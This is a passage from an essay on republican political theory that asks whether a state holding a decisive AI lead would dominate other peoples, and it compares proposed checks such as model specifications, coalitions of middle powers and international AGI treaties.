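Lake's later work examines who inside a country accepts foreign rule. In *How to Run an Empire*, Lake (2020) argues that the United States rules indirectly, by supporting local groups that want roughly what it wants. He contrasts Adolfo Díaz, twice president of Nicaragua in the early twentieth century, with Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor. Díaz had few supporters and relied on American marines, whereas Adenauer kept winning elections. Lake expects the result to be autocratic and illegitimate when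 the friendly group is small. When the group is large, indirect rule is compatible with democracy and looks voluntary. In *Indirect Rule*, Lake counts anti-Americanism among the consequences, which a review from PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, attributes to American support for one side leaving the other worse off. Díaz's agreement with the United States is therefore poor evidence of what Nicaraguans wanted, while Adenauer's is fairly good evidence of what West Germans wanted.

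Western Europe is the most favourable case for the reply, but it was also where American power was most open to challenge. In 1966 France left NATO's military command and told the United States to remove its troops, and they went. Ten years earlier, Soviet tanks had crushed Hungary's attempt to leave the Soviet alliance. The United States could hardly have kept its French bases by force without wrecking the alliance they served. Republicans can therefore agree that the French had little to complain about, since they could end the arrangement peacefully. No country could peacefully end an AI hegemon's power over it, so the French example doesn't help the hegemon's defenders.

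John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, thinks institutions made American power acceptable. In *After Victory* (2001) and *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), he argues that the United States deliberately restrained itself after 1945. Alliances and international organisations gave weaker states a regular say, and American politics was open enough for foreign governments to lobby in Washington. As other countries organised their affairs around these institutions, leaving became more disruptive for everyone, including the United States. Pettit could count this as a partial check, but it would stop being one if a president decided leaving was worth the disruption.

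Kristol and Kagan (1996) argued more bluntly, in *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy*, that the United States should aim for "benevolent global hegemony", and said that most major powers preferred this to the alternatives. They thought America's allies worried more that it would withdraw than that it would be too dominant. They also quoted a Serbian politician's remark that American satellites were better off than other countries. In a later essay, *The Present Danger*, Kagan and Kristol conceded that opponents mainly resented American power itself, and that a more restrained foreign policy would not remove their resentment. Republican theorists would agree with these opponents that the power itself is the problem.

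A more modest defence is that rules between states need somebody to enforce them. Skidelsky (2026), in *What comes after America's retreat?*, thinks that states keep some treaties because it suits them, but that international law as a whole depends on a leading power able and willing to uphold it. If this is right, hegemony brings large benefits, but it could still wrong those subject to it.

### When the hegemon changes its mind

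Kagan, who once recommended benevolent hegemony, now thinks it is over. In *America vs. the World* (2026), he writes that the United States remained strong enough to sustain the old order but decided it no longer wanted to. He expects it to use the same strength to destroy that order. Brookings' *Whose rules?* also describes the 2025 tariffs as hitting both allies and rivals. If Kagan is right, the United States kept its power and lost only its benevolence, which is the kind of change that republican theorists think even a kind master's slave has reason to fear.

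It also makes the main benefit Lake describes look less attractive. Allies had saved money on defence for decades by relying on American protection, so when American policy changed, they had weaker armies than they might have had. A country that let an AI hegemon run its cyber defences would also save money, but it would risk having weaker defences of its own if the hegemon's policy changed.

The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, described the weaker side's position in a speech at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, while President Trump was pressing Denmark to give up Greenland. He said that a middle power that negotiates alone with a hegemon gives a "performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination" (Carney 2026, *Davos 2026*). According to *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026), he called the old rules-based order "partially false" because the strongest states exempted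 themselves from the rules when it suited them. But he also credited American hegemony with providing public goods such as open sea lanes.

Carney admitted that countries like Canada had known about the gap between the rules and reality but had mostly kept quiet. He compared them to a shopkeeper in an essay by the Czech dissident Václav Havel, who puts a communist slogan in his window to avoid trouble. If he is right, allied governments' past praise for the American order is weaker evidence than Kristol and Kagan took it to be. His admission also suggests that these governments' representatives often failed Pettit's straight-talk test, although nobody was threatening them.

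### Those who call the present order a grave wrong

Smith rejects the premise that the present order does no serious wrong. He argues that domination is always at least *pro tanto* wrong and that much of the power in international politics is dominating. He considers several proposed reforms, including a league of free republics, a world state and a network of global institutions, and argues that each would either leave people dominated or be impossible to reach without damaging existing just relations within legitimate states. Reformers may have to do wrong and hope that success will justify it. Smith therefore thinks that the present order is very hard to remedy by permissible means, but that this difficulty does not excuse it.

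Critics can add that the people who call the order tolerable seldom live at the bottom of it. Lake, Ikenberry, Kristol and Kagan are all Americans. Buckinx and colleagues' first examples of people dominated across borders are undocumented immigrants, indigenous peoples and the global poor, who had little part in the debate about American hegemony. Yet some of the keenest supporters of American power have lived under it or wanted to. Many Estonians would like more American soldiers in their country because they are much more afraid of Russia. They have good reason to want American protection while Russia is next door, but that doesn't mean they would have no complaint if the United States could overrule their parliament at will.

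The premise that the present order is not a grave wrong is thus most plausible where weaker states can check the stronger one or leave. Elsewhere, defenders of the order usually point to its benefits or to the lack of a better alternative. Those considerations would make the wrong easier to accept but would not remove it.

### Whether AI hegemony would differ only in degree

Suppose a town has thirty cotton mills, each with a different owner. If one owner sacks a weaver, she can find work at another mill. If that owner buys the other mills one by one, each purchase only slightly increases his power over her, but after the last one he can stop her from working in the town at all. Differences in degree can therefore add up to a difference that matters morally.

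Lake's 2020 model shows how this could happen between states. It places policy on a scale from 0, which is what the dominant state's opponents in the weaker country want, to 1, which is what the dominant state wants. If the dominant state would win a war with probability *p* and suffer losses *c*, measured on the same scale, it can expect to gain *p* − *c* by fighting. The weaker country's leader must concede at least that much to avoid an attack. If a great power had a 0.9 chance of winning but would suffer losses of 0.7, the weaker country would have to concede only 0.2. If AI raised the chance of victory to 0.99 and cut the losses to 0.04, the weaker country would have to concede 0.95, nearly everything, to avoid a war.

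Those numbers are invented, and a benevolent hegemon would not attack a country to get its way. In the model, its scruples would make fighting less attractive to it, and strong enough scruples would reduce the required concession to nothing. But the weaker country would have no control over the hegemon's scruples.

| | American primacy in the 1990s | Nuclear deterrence | An AI hegemon |
|---|---|---|---|
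| Cost of interfering | High for invasions, lower for sanctions | Ruinous if anyone uses the weapons | Low enough that others can't deter it |
| Choices exposed | Mainly defence, trade and borrowing, and sometimes who governs | Survival, and little else | Possibly anything that depends on computers |
| Cooperation needed | Soldiers, voters and allies with bases | A short chain of command | Possibly only a few officials and engineers |
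| Chance of exit | Fair for most allies, at a price | None, since missiles can reach any country | Poor |
| Rivals | No equal, but Russia and China had nuclear weapons | Several nuclear states | None that could check it |
| Reversibility | Needed new money and public support every year | States can cut arsenals but not forget how to build them | Unknown, possibly very low |

American primacy needed a lot of people, including voters, who could have ended it by refusing to pay for it. In 1996, according to Kristol and Kagan, the United States was spending about $260 billion a year on defence and had 100,000 troops in Western Europe and 35,000 in South Korea. They wanted another $60–80 billion a year, and they worried that most Americans neither understood the country's role in the world nor took part in it.

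Allies could refuse too. Lake points out that a state needs local bases to use force far from home, and that the United States had to withdraw from the Saudi bases it had used in the 1991 Gulf War. In March 2003 the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkey, so the army could not open a northern front on the scale it had planned.

An AI hegemon might not have to ask other countries for their cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused. The paper is mainly about coups inside a country, but the same reasoning applies to power abroad. If software could freeze Turkey's payments from an office in Virginia, the hegemon would not need a base in Turkey, and perhaps would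 not need anyone who could refuse on grounds of conscience.

Defenders of the reply can answer that technology has long been making interference easier. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat, and the Serbian government withdrew its forces from Kosovo. Sanctions also need few soldiers. These examples are a good reason to doubt that AI would bring a wholly new kind of power, but they don't show that the increase in power would be small.

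The presence of rivals probably matters most, because it gives weaker states other partners to turn to. The Greek Courier (2026) reported that shortly before his speech, Carney made a deal with China on electric vehicles and farm products, and that he was also courting Qatar. A writer in the Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026) complains that a country using American technology companies leaves its digital sovereignty to the "whims" of the US government. Canada can still turn to other suppliers, but an AI hegemon could cut it off from them. Giving up AI altogether wouldn't help Canada either, since the hegemon could still hack into its banks.

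The comparison favours the AI hegemon in one respect, because the hegemon is assumed to be benevolent, whereas the United States severely damaged Panama's economy. People who measure freedom by the probability of interference could therefore think that weaker peoples would be freer under the hegemon than they are now. But this compares an ideal ruler with real ones, and a real AI hegemon might be no kinder than the states people complain about today.

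Parts of the comparison are true by the definition of AI hegemony, so they aren't evidence about whether any state will achieve it. For example, a leader that other states couldn't check would have no effective rivals. Claims about how many choices the leader could interfere with, and how few people it would need, are forecasts. They would be wrong if cyber defence kept up with attack, or if AI systems continued to depend on large numbers of engineers and factory workers. How long the hegemony would last is even less certain.

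The reply shows that objectors have to be consistent. Someone who thinks it would be gravely wrong for an AI hegemon to have power over Kenya's budget can't dismiss the power that the dollar gives the United States today, though they may decide that the present order is worse than they had thought. The reply also shows that a people may reasonably prefer a powerful protector to the alternatives it actually has, as many Estonians do. But to show that AI hegemony would wrong nobody, its defenders need an example of a people that had no way to check the power over it and still had no complaint. France doesn't qualify, because in 1966 it could tell American troops to leave.

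## How a leading state's power could be checked

By definition, nobody can check an AI hegemon, but a state with a long lead in AI may not be a hegemon yet, and others might still gain some control over its power. Wood argues in *Republican International Relations* that people can be free from foreign domination only if all nations are so equal in power that none can impose its will on another with impunity, or if all nations live under a global sovereign that protects the weak. If Wood is right, a leading state's good behaviour and promises are not enough unless they give other peoples some real power over it.

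### Limits a leader sets for itself

The obvious check is the leading state's own constitution, because it already exists. A president who wanted to use AI to wreck Portugal's economy might have to get past a legislature and the courts, and would later face the voters.

Republican theorists object that the limits a state sets for itself are not a secure check, because the state can usually lift them. In 1976 the US Congress banned covert military aid to armed groups in Angola. It repealed the ban in 1985, and the next year the United States began sending missiles to Angolan rebels. The ban may have protected Angola's government for nine years, but Angolans had no vote on either decision.

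Constitutional limits are much harder to lift than an act of Congress, but they may protect only the leading state's own citizens. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), American agents had searched a Mexican man's homes in Mexico without a warrant. The US Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches did not protect him there. A Kenyan journalist whose files an American AI had read would therefore have a weaker case in an American court than an American journalist would. Foreigners do have some rights, but American judges decide how far those rights go. In 2008 the same court let prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention.

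A hegemon could let Kenyans sue in its courts and even let other peoples appoint some of the judges. That would give foreigners a small share of control, as long as the hegemon obeyed the judgments.

Even the leading state's own citizens might lose their protection. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argues that superintelligence tends to concentrate power, because human labour would soon be worthless, whoever could spend the most on computing could out-think everyone else, and a whole army could in principle be loyal to one person.

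Strikes can defeat a coup, so people would lose a check on power if their labour lost its value. When right-wing officers seized Berlin in March 1920, a general strike stopped the city's trains and cut off its power, and civil servants refused to carry out the new government's orders. The coup collapsed within days. A leader with machines to run the railways and ministries could have ignored the strike.

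In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that now is the time to make it impossible for a small group to take over the government. Someone might seize control of a country with AI of only intermediate ability, and more powerful AI could not then restore the balance, because the usurper would control that too. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that almost every American would now agree that such a takeover should be impossible, but that once it becomes clear who stands to gain from AI, those people will resist any restrictions.

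This argument is strongest if AI improves quickly and few people control it. If progress is slow and many companies and agencies have similar systems, no faction's AI could easily defeat all the others. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests buying military AI from several suppliers, which would help for the same reason.

People abroad cannot vote in the hegemon's elections, but they still have a stake in whether a coup happens there. A coup would put the hegemon's power in the hands of someone its voters had not chosen and could not remove.

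### AI that refuses orders

Developers might build limits into the AI itself. They already write specifications for how a model should behave and train the model to follow them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a specification could require a model to refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones. They admit that some cases would be hard. For example, if a president gave an order that might break the constitution, it is unclear how sure the AI should be that it did before refusing.

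The same method could protect foreigners. Suppose every model the US government uses refuses to shut down another country's power grid. In one way this is better than a law, because a president who is willing to ignore the law still can't use those models to carry out the attack.

How much the models' specification protects Portugal depends on who can retrain them. If the US president can order retraining, Portugal is safe only until he does. If nobody can retrain them, any mistake in the specification is permanent, and Americans and Portuguese both live under a machine they cannot correct, as Sparrow describes. If retraining needs the consent of other governments, Portugal has a real check on American power, but the United States would have to accept this arrangement while it was strong enough to refuse.

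Other governments would also have to know that the models followed the specification. MacAskill and Moorhouse think proof of this would make treaties easier, since each country would know how the other's AI would act in almost any situation. Inspectors would need to check every copy, including those in military data centres. Even then, a government could train a secret model with no such limits.

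### Promises made before anyone has won

A state has more reason to accept limits while it doesn't know whether it will win the race to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that the United States and China agree in advance that whichever of them wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

Suppose a state thinks it has a 20% chance of winning the race for AI dominance. A deal might guarantee it 20% of the world's power and resources, while competing would give it a 20% chance of getting everything and otherwise nothing. The average is the same, so a state that cared only about averages would be indifferent. But the first fifth is probably worth much more to a country than the last, because it includes survival and self-government.

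A simple way to represent this is to value a share at its square root. The sure 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, which is more than twice the gamble's value of 0.2 × √1, or 0.2. The square root is a cautious choice because it implies less risk aversion than US federal cost-benefit guidelines assume for people's wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if a contest might prevent the world from reaching great abundance, each side could end up with more by settling for a smaller share of a much larger total.

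Overconfidence could still prevent a deal. If the United States and China each thought they had a 70% chance of winning, each would hold out for at least 49% (0.7²), and an even split would be just enough for both. If each put its chances at 75%, each would want at least 56%, and no division would satisfy both. If a government thought life in a world mostly run by its enemy was hardly worth having, the square root would be the wrong formula for how it values its share, and it might prefer to gamble.

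The larger problem is that the winner will no longer have any reason to share, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge. If nobody could enforce a promise to share, the loser would be at the winner's mercy.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* mentions three ways to enforce such a deal: iterated growth, AI-enabled self-commitment and third-party enforcement. Iterated growth might mean that the two sides expand in small steps and stop if either breaks the terms. For self-commitment, each side could build AI that was bound to hand over the other's share, and let the other inspect it beforehand. Third parties can enforce a deal only if they can hurt the winner, and none would be strong enough to hurt an AI hegemon. All three methods would therefore have to be working before the lead became overwhelming. If they did work, the loser would have some control over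 the winner, so the winner would not be a hegemon over it.

Such deals could also be foolish. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* recommends a cap on the share of future resources that anyone can stake, proof that the parties understand what they are signing, and a way to void deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made. These precautions seem sensible for private bets between rich people, but the last could undo an agreement between states, because a winner that regretted its promise would have a strong incentive to claim the deal was misconceived.

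A deal between the United States and China would also do little for Kenya. The two rivals are generous because neither knows whether it will lose. Kenya knows it won't win the race, so it has no chance of victory to trade for a guaranteed share. If the rivals split the world's power equally, Kenyans would have two possible masters instead of one. That might be an improvement, since Kenyans could play the two off against each other, but only if the deal didn't also divide the world into two zones of control.

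### The free-rider problem

In *A Republican Law of Peoples*, Pettit suggests that weaker states should join forces to resist a state that none of them could resist alone. Such a coalition can be weaker than the leading state, as long as it is strong enough to deter that state from interfering.

The European Union has checked American power in trade. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and the EU threatened to tax about $2 billion worth of American goods, including oranges from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003, under pressure that a small member such as Portugal could not have exerted alone.

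Coalitions are hard to form because each country would like the others to pay. Suppose ten countries are each considering whether to put $5 billion into a shared computing centre, and every $1 billion contributed is worth $0.3 billion to each of the ten. If they all pay, each gets $15 billion in benefits, a net gain of $10 billion. But a country that stays out while the other nine pay gains $13.5 billion. If all ten governments reason like this, nobody builds the centre.

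Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) proposes to solve this by giving access only to contributors. In the example, a country that contributed nothing would get nothing, so all ten would do better to contribute. Contributions could be money, technology, energy, data or promises to buy. Major decisions about who gets what would need a supermajority, so that no member could dominate the others or extract concessions by blocking a decision.

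A coalition can keep countries that don't pay from using its computers, but it can't as easily keep them from benefiting from deterrence. If the coalition made the United States less willing to cut anyone off, countries that had paid nothing would be safer too. The United States could also persuade individual members to leave by offering them special access to its best models. Brookings would let members make separate deals with American and Chinese firms, but not deals that undermined the coalition's security. Long-term purchasing commitments would give members another reason to stay.

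### What a coalition could build

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Japan, South Korea and Europe would pool whatever needs great scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and some datasets, while each country kept control of how it used the results. They would still depend on others, buying American chips and using Chinese models where that was cheap and safe, but they would have enough alternatives that no single dependency led to "political subordination". This is close to what republicans want, since their objection to domination applies to lopsided power, not ordinary trade.

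The plan would start from Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is building AI for robots and factories. South Korea would contribute memory chips and its own models. Its government says the country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. But Noetra's computing cluster will use about 27,500 American chips, so Washington could still block replacements. Brookings suggests that the members stockpile chips together, support their own chipmakers and keep open-weight models in reserve.

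Brookings thinks a serious effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. The EU and its members are offering up to €10 billion of public money for a set of large AI data centres, while five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Public purchasing is a more promising source of money. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so spending 1% of that with the coalition's suppliers would give them €20 billion a year in orders.

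Europe has succeeded at this kind of project with the aircraft maker Airbus and failed with Gaia-X, a plan for European cloud computing. According to Brookings, Airbus had a company responsible for delivering planes and customers with binding orders, while Gaia-X produced years of work on standards but no serious competitor to the American firms.

Some people think middle powers should not try to build the most advanced models. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, say these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting AI to their own governments and economies. The Tony Blair Institute agrees that most of AI's value will come from using it. Leicht has also made the case for allied democracies to build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed. He thinks a country without them would have little economic leverage if a dominant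 power wanted its land or a military base.

Using AI well makes a country richer, but it is much less clear that it makes the country safer from domination. Forethought argues that the more middle powers use frontier AI, the more it would cost AI companies to cut them off. That gives the companies a reason to resist an order like the one the US government gave in June 2026, but the government itself might care less about lost sales. A cutoff would also usually hurt the customer more than the supplier. For example, if Portugal's hospitals lost their scheduling system, patients would miss operations, while the American supplier would lose a contract.

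The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) says in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that plans for Europe to gain influence by tying its industry to American labs are a recipe for further capture. She is right that integration alone does not give Europe the power to say no. Europe would also need to keep something the labs could not easily replace, such as control of the factories' data.

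### Which measures work in which future

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) offer a way to compare these strategies in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, published in October by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They argue that the right choice depends on how fast frontier AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four possible worlds: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

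Chokepoint World, the scenario closest to AI hegemony, combines fast AI progress with a large gap between the leader and its rivals. A company or small group builds systems that others can't copy, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and China falls further behind. American security agencies then restrict access to the best models. For some middle powers, the best protection may be to make something the United States can't do without. Winter-Levy and colleagues think such chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most.

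Europe, Japan and South Korea already hold several chokepoints, including the machines that print advanced chips and much of the world's supply of memory. Brookings doesn't want them to use these positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they hope to avoid. It expects Washington to react badly even without such pressure, perhaps by restricting chip sales or using its security alliances to keep countries out. But just as a hegemon can control others without threatening them, a chokepoint can restrain the United States without a threat if American officials know that the machines might stop coming. This would be domination in reverse only if the United States couldn't retaliate, because otherwise each side has a check on the other.

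The table shows where each measure should work best. The first row is Carnegie's view, and the others follow from what the two variables mean.

| Measure | Where it should work best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain chokepoints | Almost everywhere, but above all with fast progress and a large gap | Few countries have one, and the leader may find a substitute |
| Pooled computing and models | Slow progress, which gives a coalition time to build | Still needs American chips |
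| Open-weight models | A small gap, at either speed | The companies that release them may stop |
| Faster use of AI | A small gap, which leaves a choice of suppliers | Can deepen dependence on one supplier |

Time is a serious problem for the pooled projects. Noetra plans one major model for around 2028 and another, for robots, around 2030, and the EU doesn't expect its first new data centres to open until about mid-2028. In a November 2026 letter to his investors, Aschenbrenner forecasts superintelligence in 2028, after AGI but earlier than he expected in 2024. If he is right, the coalition will be opening its data centres as the race ends. Very fast progress could also weaken chokepoints, since a sufficiently capable AI might help the United States design its own version of a Dutch machine. Building the factory would still take years.

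Open-weight models are already available. *The Great AI Game*, by the Austrian institute oiip, calls their ability to catch up with the leading models within months the great equaliser, "for now". They protect a country much better against a refusal to supply AI than against an attack that uses AI. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model needn't worry much about losing access to a better one, because a model that is some months out of date can still schedule operations well. But the same model may be no use against an attacker with the latest system.

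Many observers doubt that any of this will bring real independence. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make matters worse. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, says self-sufficiency is logistically impossible for most countries and wants them to seek influence without full control. Republican theorists can accept this, because a people can rely on foreign suppliers and still be free from domination, as long as it can refuse their demands without disaster.

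The poorest countries would gain least from a coalition of this kind. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, wants middle powers to form small partnerships around complementary strengths, which leaves out countries with little to offer. Kenya might join by offering cheap geothermal power for a data centre. Otherwise, it would have to buy AI from the coalition on the coalition's terms, and a group strong enough to stand up to the United States could easily cut Kenya off.

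## Whether international control of frontier AI would dominate smaller states

International control of frontier AI, a more ambitious idea than a coalition of middle powers, is meant to stop any single government from using the technology against the rest. But Pettit holds that an international agency can also dominate a people, so this arrangement would free Kenya only if Kenya had some control over the agency.

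### Who would decide under each plan

Proposals for building AI jointly often use CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model. Its members pay roughly according to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has the same vote as Slovakia. CERN does no military work and publishes its results. An AI project could copy the voting rule but could hardly be as open, since anyone could run a dangerous model once the project had published it.

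Intelsat is a less equal model. The United States and its partners founded it in 1964 to run the first global system of communications satellites. Members had votes in proportion to their investment, and the United States started with 61%. From 1973, a permanent agreement capped any one member's share at 40%. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests this model for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people in every field) because its uses would probably be mainly commercial. The paper does not claim that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN.

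The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a detailed version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. A few democracies would found the project and ban frontier training outside it. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and "call the shots day to day", while other countries would have real influence over only a few decisions. MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI and also to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. He keeps the other countries' role narrow partly because he thinks this makes the plan more feasible.

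The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and its board of 35 states can report a violator to the UN Security Council. An AI version would inspect data centres and training runs without building any AI systems itself. It could accuse a country of cheating, but other states would have to decide on any punishment.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, has drafted a treaty with a much stronger inspectorate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetical operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese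 inspector, both present at the site.

The United States and China would also be the only founding members of the treaty's Executive Council, which would set policy and appoint the head of the technical staff. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto what the staff decided. The council could admit new members, or invite other countries to join a debate without giving them a vote. Scher and colleagues defend this structure as reflecting who leads in AI, and say the treaty can adapt faster if few countries have to approve changes.

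Britain's plan is much milder. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs it in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve purposes like medicine and be kept from bad actors. Britain has not announced a new international body to enforce these guardrails, so power would stay with national governments.

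Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, says the British plan needs the support of the United States and China. They may be willing to sign something, since both backed a light-touch framework that the whole G20 accepted in September, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). But TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) explains that the framework favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs. When the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI at the G20 summit in November 2025, Deccan Herald noted that the United States had already rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control". A compact without an enforcer would not dominate any state, but it would also do little to stop a hegemon from dominating all the others.

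### Whether states can control an agency

Pettit's chapter *Legitimate International Institutions* compares an international agency's power over the states it regulates with a state's power over its citizens. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* he assesses how serious the danger of domination is, judging that states can keep international agencies accountable and that those agencies are too weak to restrain strong states.

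Two episodes from the months before the Iraq war support him, though in the first the agency was accountable mostly to one member state, the United States. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The United States, which paid 22% of the organisation's budget, accused him of mismanagement. He said that his efforts to bring Iraq into the ban were getting in the way of a war. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and a tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

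In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later.

Both of Pettit's judgements depend on agencies having no money or soldiers except what states give them. An AI inspectorate would probably be in the same position. Even a badly designed one would threaten far fewer of Kenya's choices than an AI hegemon could, because it could refuse to approve a training run but could not freeze the country's payments. By contrast, a joint project that owned the world's best AI might be strong enough to restrain the United States, but it might also be too strong for its members to control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that we should expect the first AGI project to evolve into a world government.

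### Fifty-two votes out of a hundred

Votes are the most obvious way to give members control, but a country's share of the votes can be very different from its share of the power. Suppose the United States has 52 votes in a joint project, Japan 20, Britain 15 and Canada 13. If a simple majority is enough, the United States decides everything, even though the other three have 48 votes between them.

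Now suppose that important decisions need 67 votes. Six groups of members can reach that number:

- the United States and Japan (72)
- the United States and Britain (67)
- the United States, Japan and Britain (87)
- the United States, Japan and Canada (85)
- the United States, Britain and Canada (80)
- all four (100)

The Banzhaf index measures a member's power by counting the winning groups in which it is decisive, meaning that the group would lose if that member left. The United States is decisive in all six winning groups. Japan is decisive in the two without Britain, and Britain in the two without Japan. Canada is never decisive, because every group that wins with Canada would also win without it. Of these ten decisive positions, the United States has 60%, Japan and Britain 20% each, and Canada none.

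Small changes to the number of votes required can make a large difference.

| Votes needed | United States (52) | Japan (20) | Britain (15) | Canada (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 65 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 67 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 88 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If a decision requires 65 votes, the United States can win with any one partner, so Canada becomes as useful as Japan. If it requires 88, nothing passes unless all four agree. A country that joined such a project after negotiating only over its percentage might find that its votes could never affect the outcome. This happened to Luxembourg in the European Economic Community. From 1958 to 1972 it had one of the 17 votes in the council of ministers, and the usual rule required 12. Since every other member had two or four votes, Luxembourg's single vote could never be the one that brought the total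 to 12.

The index treats every group as equally likely to form, which is unrealistic. If Britain nearly always voted with the United States, the 67-vote rule would hardly restrain the Americans. Canada might also persuade the others by having a good argument or good engineers, but this would not give it control over them, since they could ignore it whenever they liked.

### Acting, blocking and standing outside

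Under the 67-vote rule, the United States cannot pass a measure alone, but it can block any measure. Japan and Britain can block one only if they vote together. Whether the power to block protects people or threatens them depends on what happens when members fail to agree. If countries may train a model unless the members forbid it, a veto protects any country that wants to train one, but if they need the members' approval, anyone with a veto can stop every other country from training.

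MIRI's draft works in the second way for training runs above 10^22 operations. If the University of Nairobi wanted to train a medical model in Swahili with 5 × 10^22 operations, either the American or the Chinese inspector could refuse. The technical staff could exempt medical projects, but either power could veto the exemption. American and Chinese officials could also interview Kenyan researchers and place auditors in organisations they considered risky.

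The two powers would be much better protected from each other, because a Chinese inspector could stop a training run in Texas and an American inspector could stop one in Shanghai. Under the treaty, each would have unchecked power over the university in Nairobi but not over the other. Simpson's problem about coalitions that might never form does not arise here, since the council would be an organised body with inspectors and a written plan.

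A defender of the draft can reply that Kenya has no sovereign liberty to risk a superintelligence, because for Pettit a people may not add to common dangers on its own. That is a good reply if Kenya wants to build a superintelligence, but it does not justify letting two foreign governments decide alone whether a hospital model is dangerous. The limit could also change. The head of the technical staff could lower it immediately for up to thirty days, and the two governments could then keep the lower limit in place.

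They might have good reasons to lower it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a run of about 4 × 10^20 operations would achieve what a run of 10^22 achieves now. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research to prevent this. But if the restrictions failed, the council would have to supervise smaller and smaller projects to achieve the same safety, and its power would extend to more of ordinary life.

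Countries outside an agreement would be worse off than powerless members. Canada, in the voting example, could at least read the documents and complain at meetings. A non-member would have no seat, yet MacAskill's project would still ban it from frontier training. In MIRI's draft, non-members that kept trying to build superintelligence would face export controls on chips, then sanctions, and finally direct efforts to disrupt their work. The justification is that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. If that is true, it is a strong reason to apply the ban to outsiders, but it also gives them a stake in how the treaty works and so a reason to have a say.

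Forethought recommends that countries outside the first AGI project receive major benefits from it. This would make exclusion less unfair, and it could save a lot of lives. But the project's members would still decide what the benefits were and when to end them, so outsiders would depend on the members' generosity, much as a slave depends on the generosity of a kind master.

### Two unequal precedents

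The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for a ban that most of the world has accepted. It divides its members into two classes. A country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a bomb before 1967, so no other country can gain that status. The five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections of their nuclear material only voluntarily, while all other members must accept them. Any amendment needs the consent of all five.

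Even so, the idea came from a small country, Ireland, which began campaigning for such a treaty at the United Nations in 1958. Many states without nuclear weapons joined because they didn't want their neighbours to get them. Weaker peoples can therefore have good reasons to accept unequal rules, but they should be careful about accepting them for ever. The treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, although the nuclear powers still had thousands of warheads, and the other states could no longer make renewal depend on disarmament.

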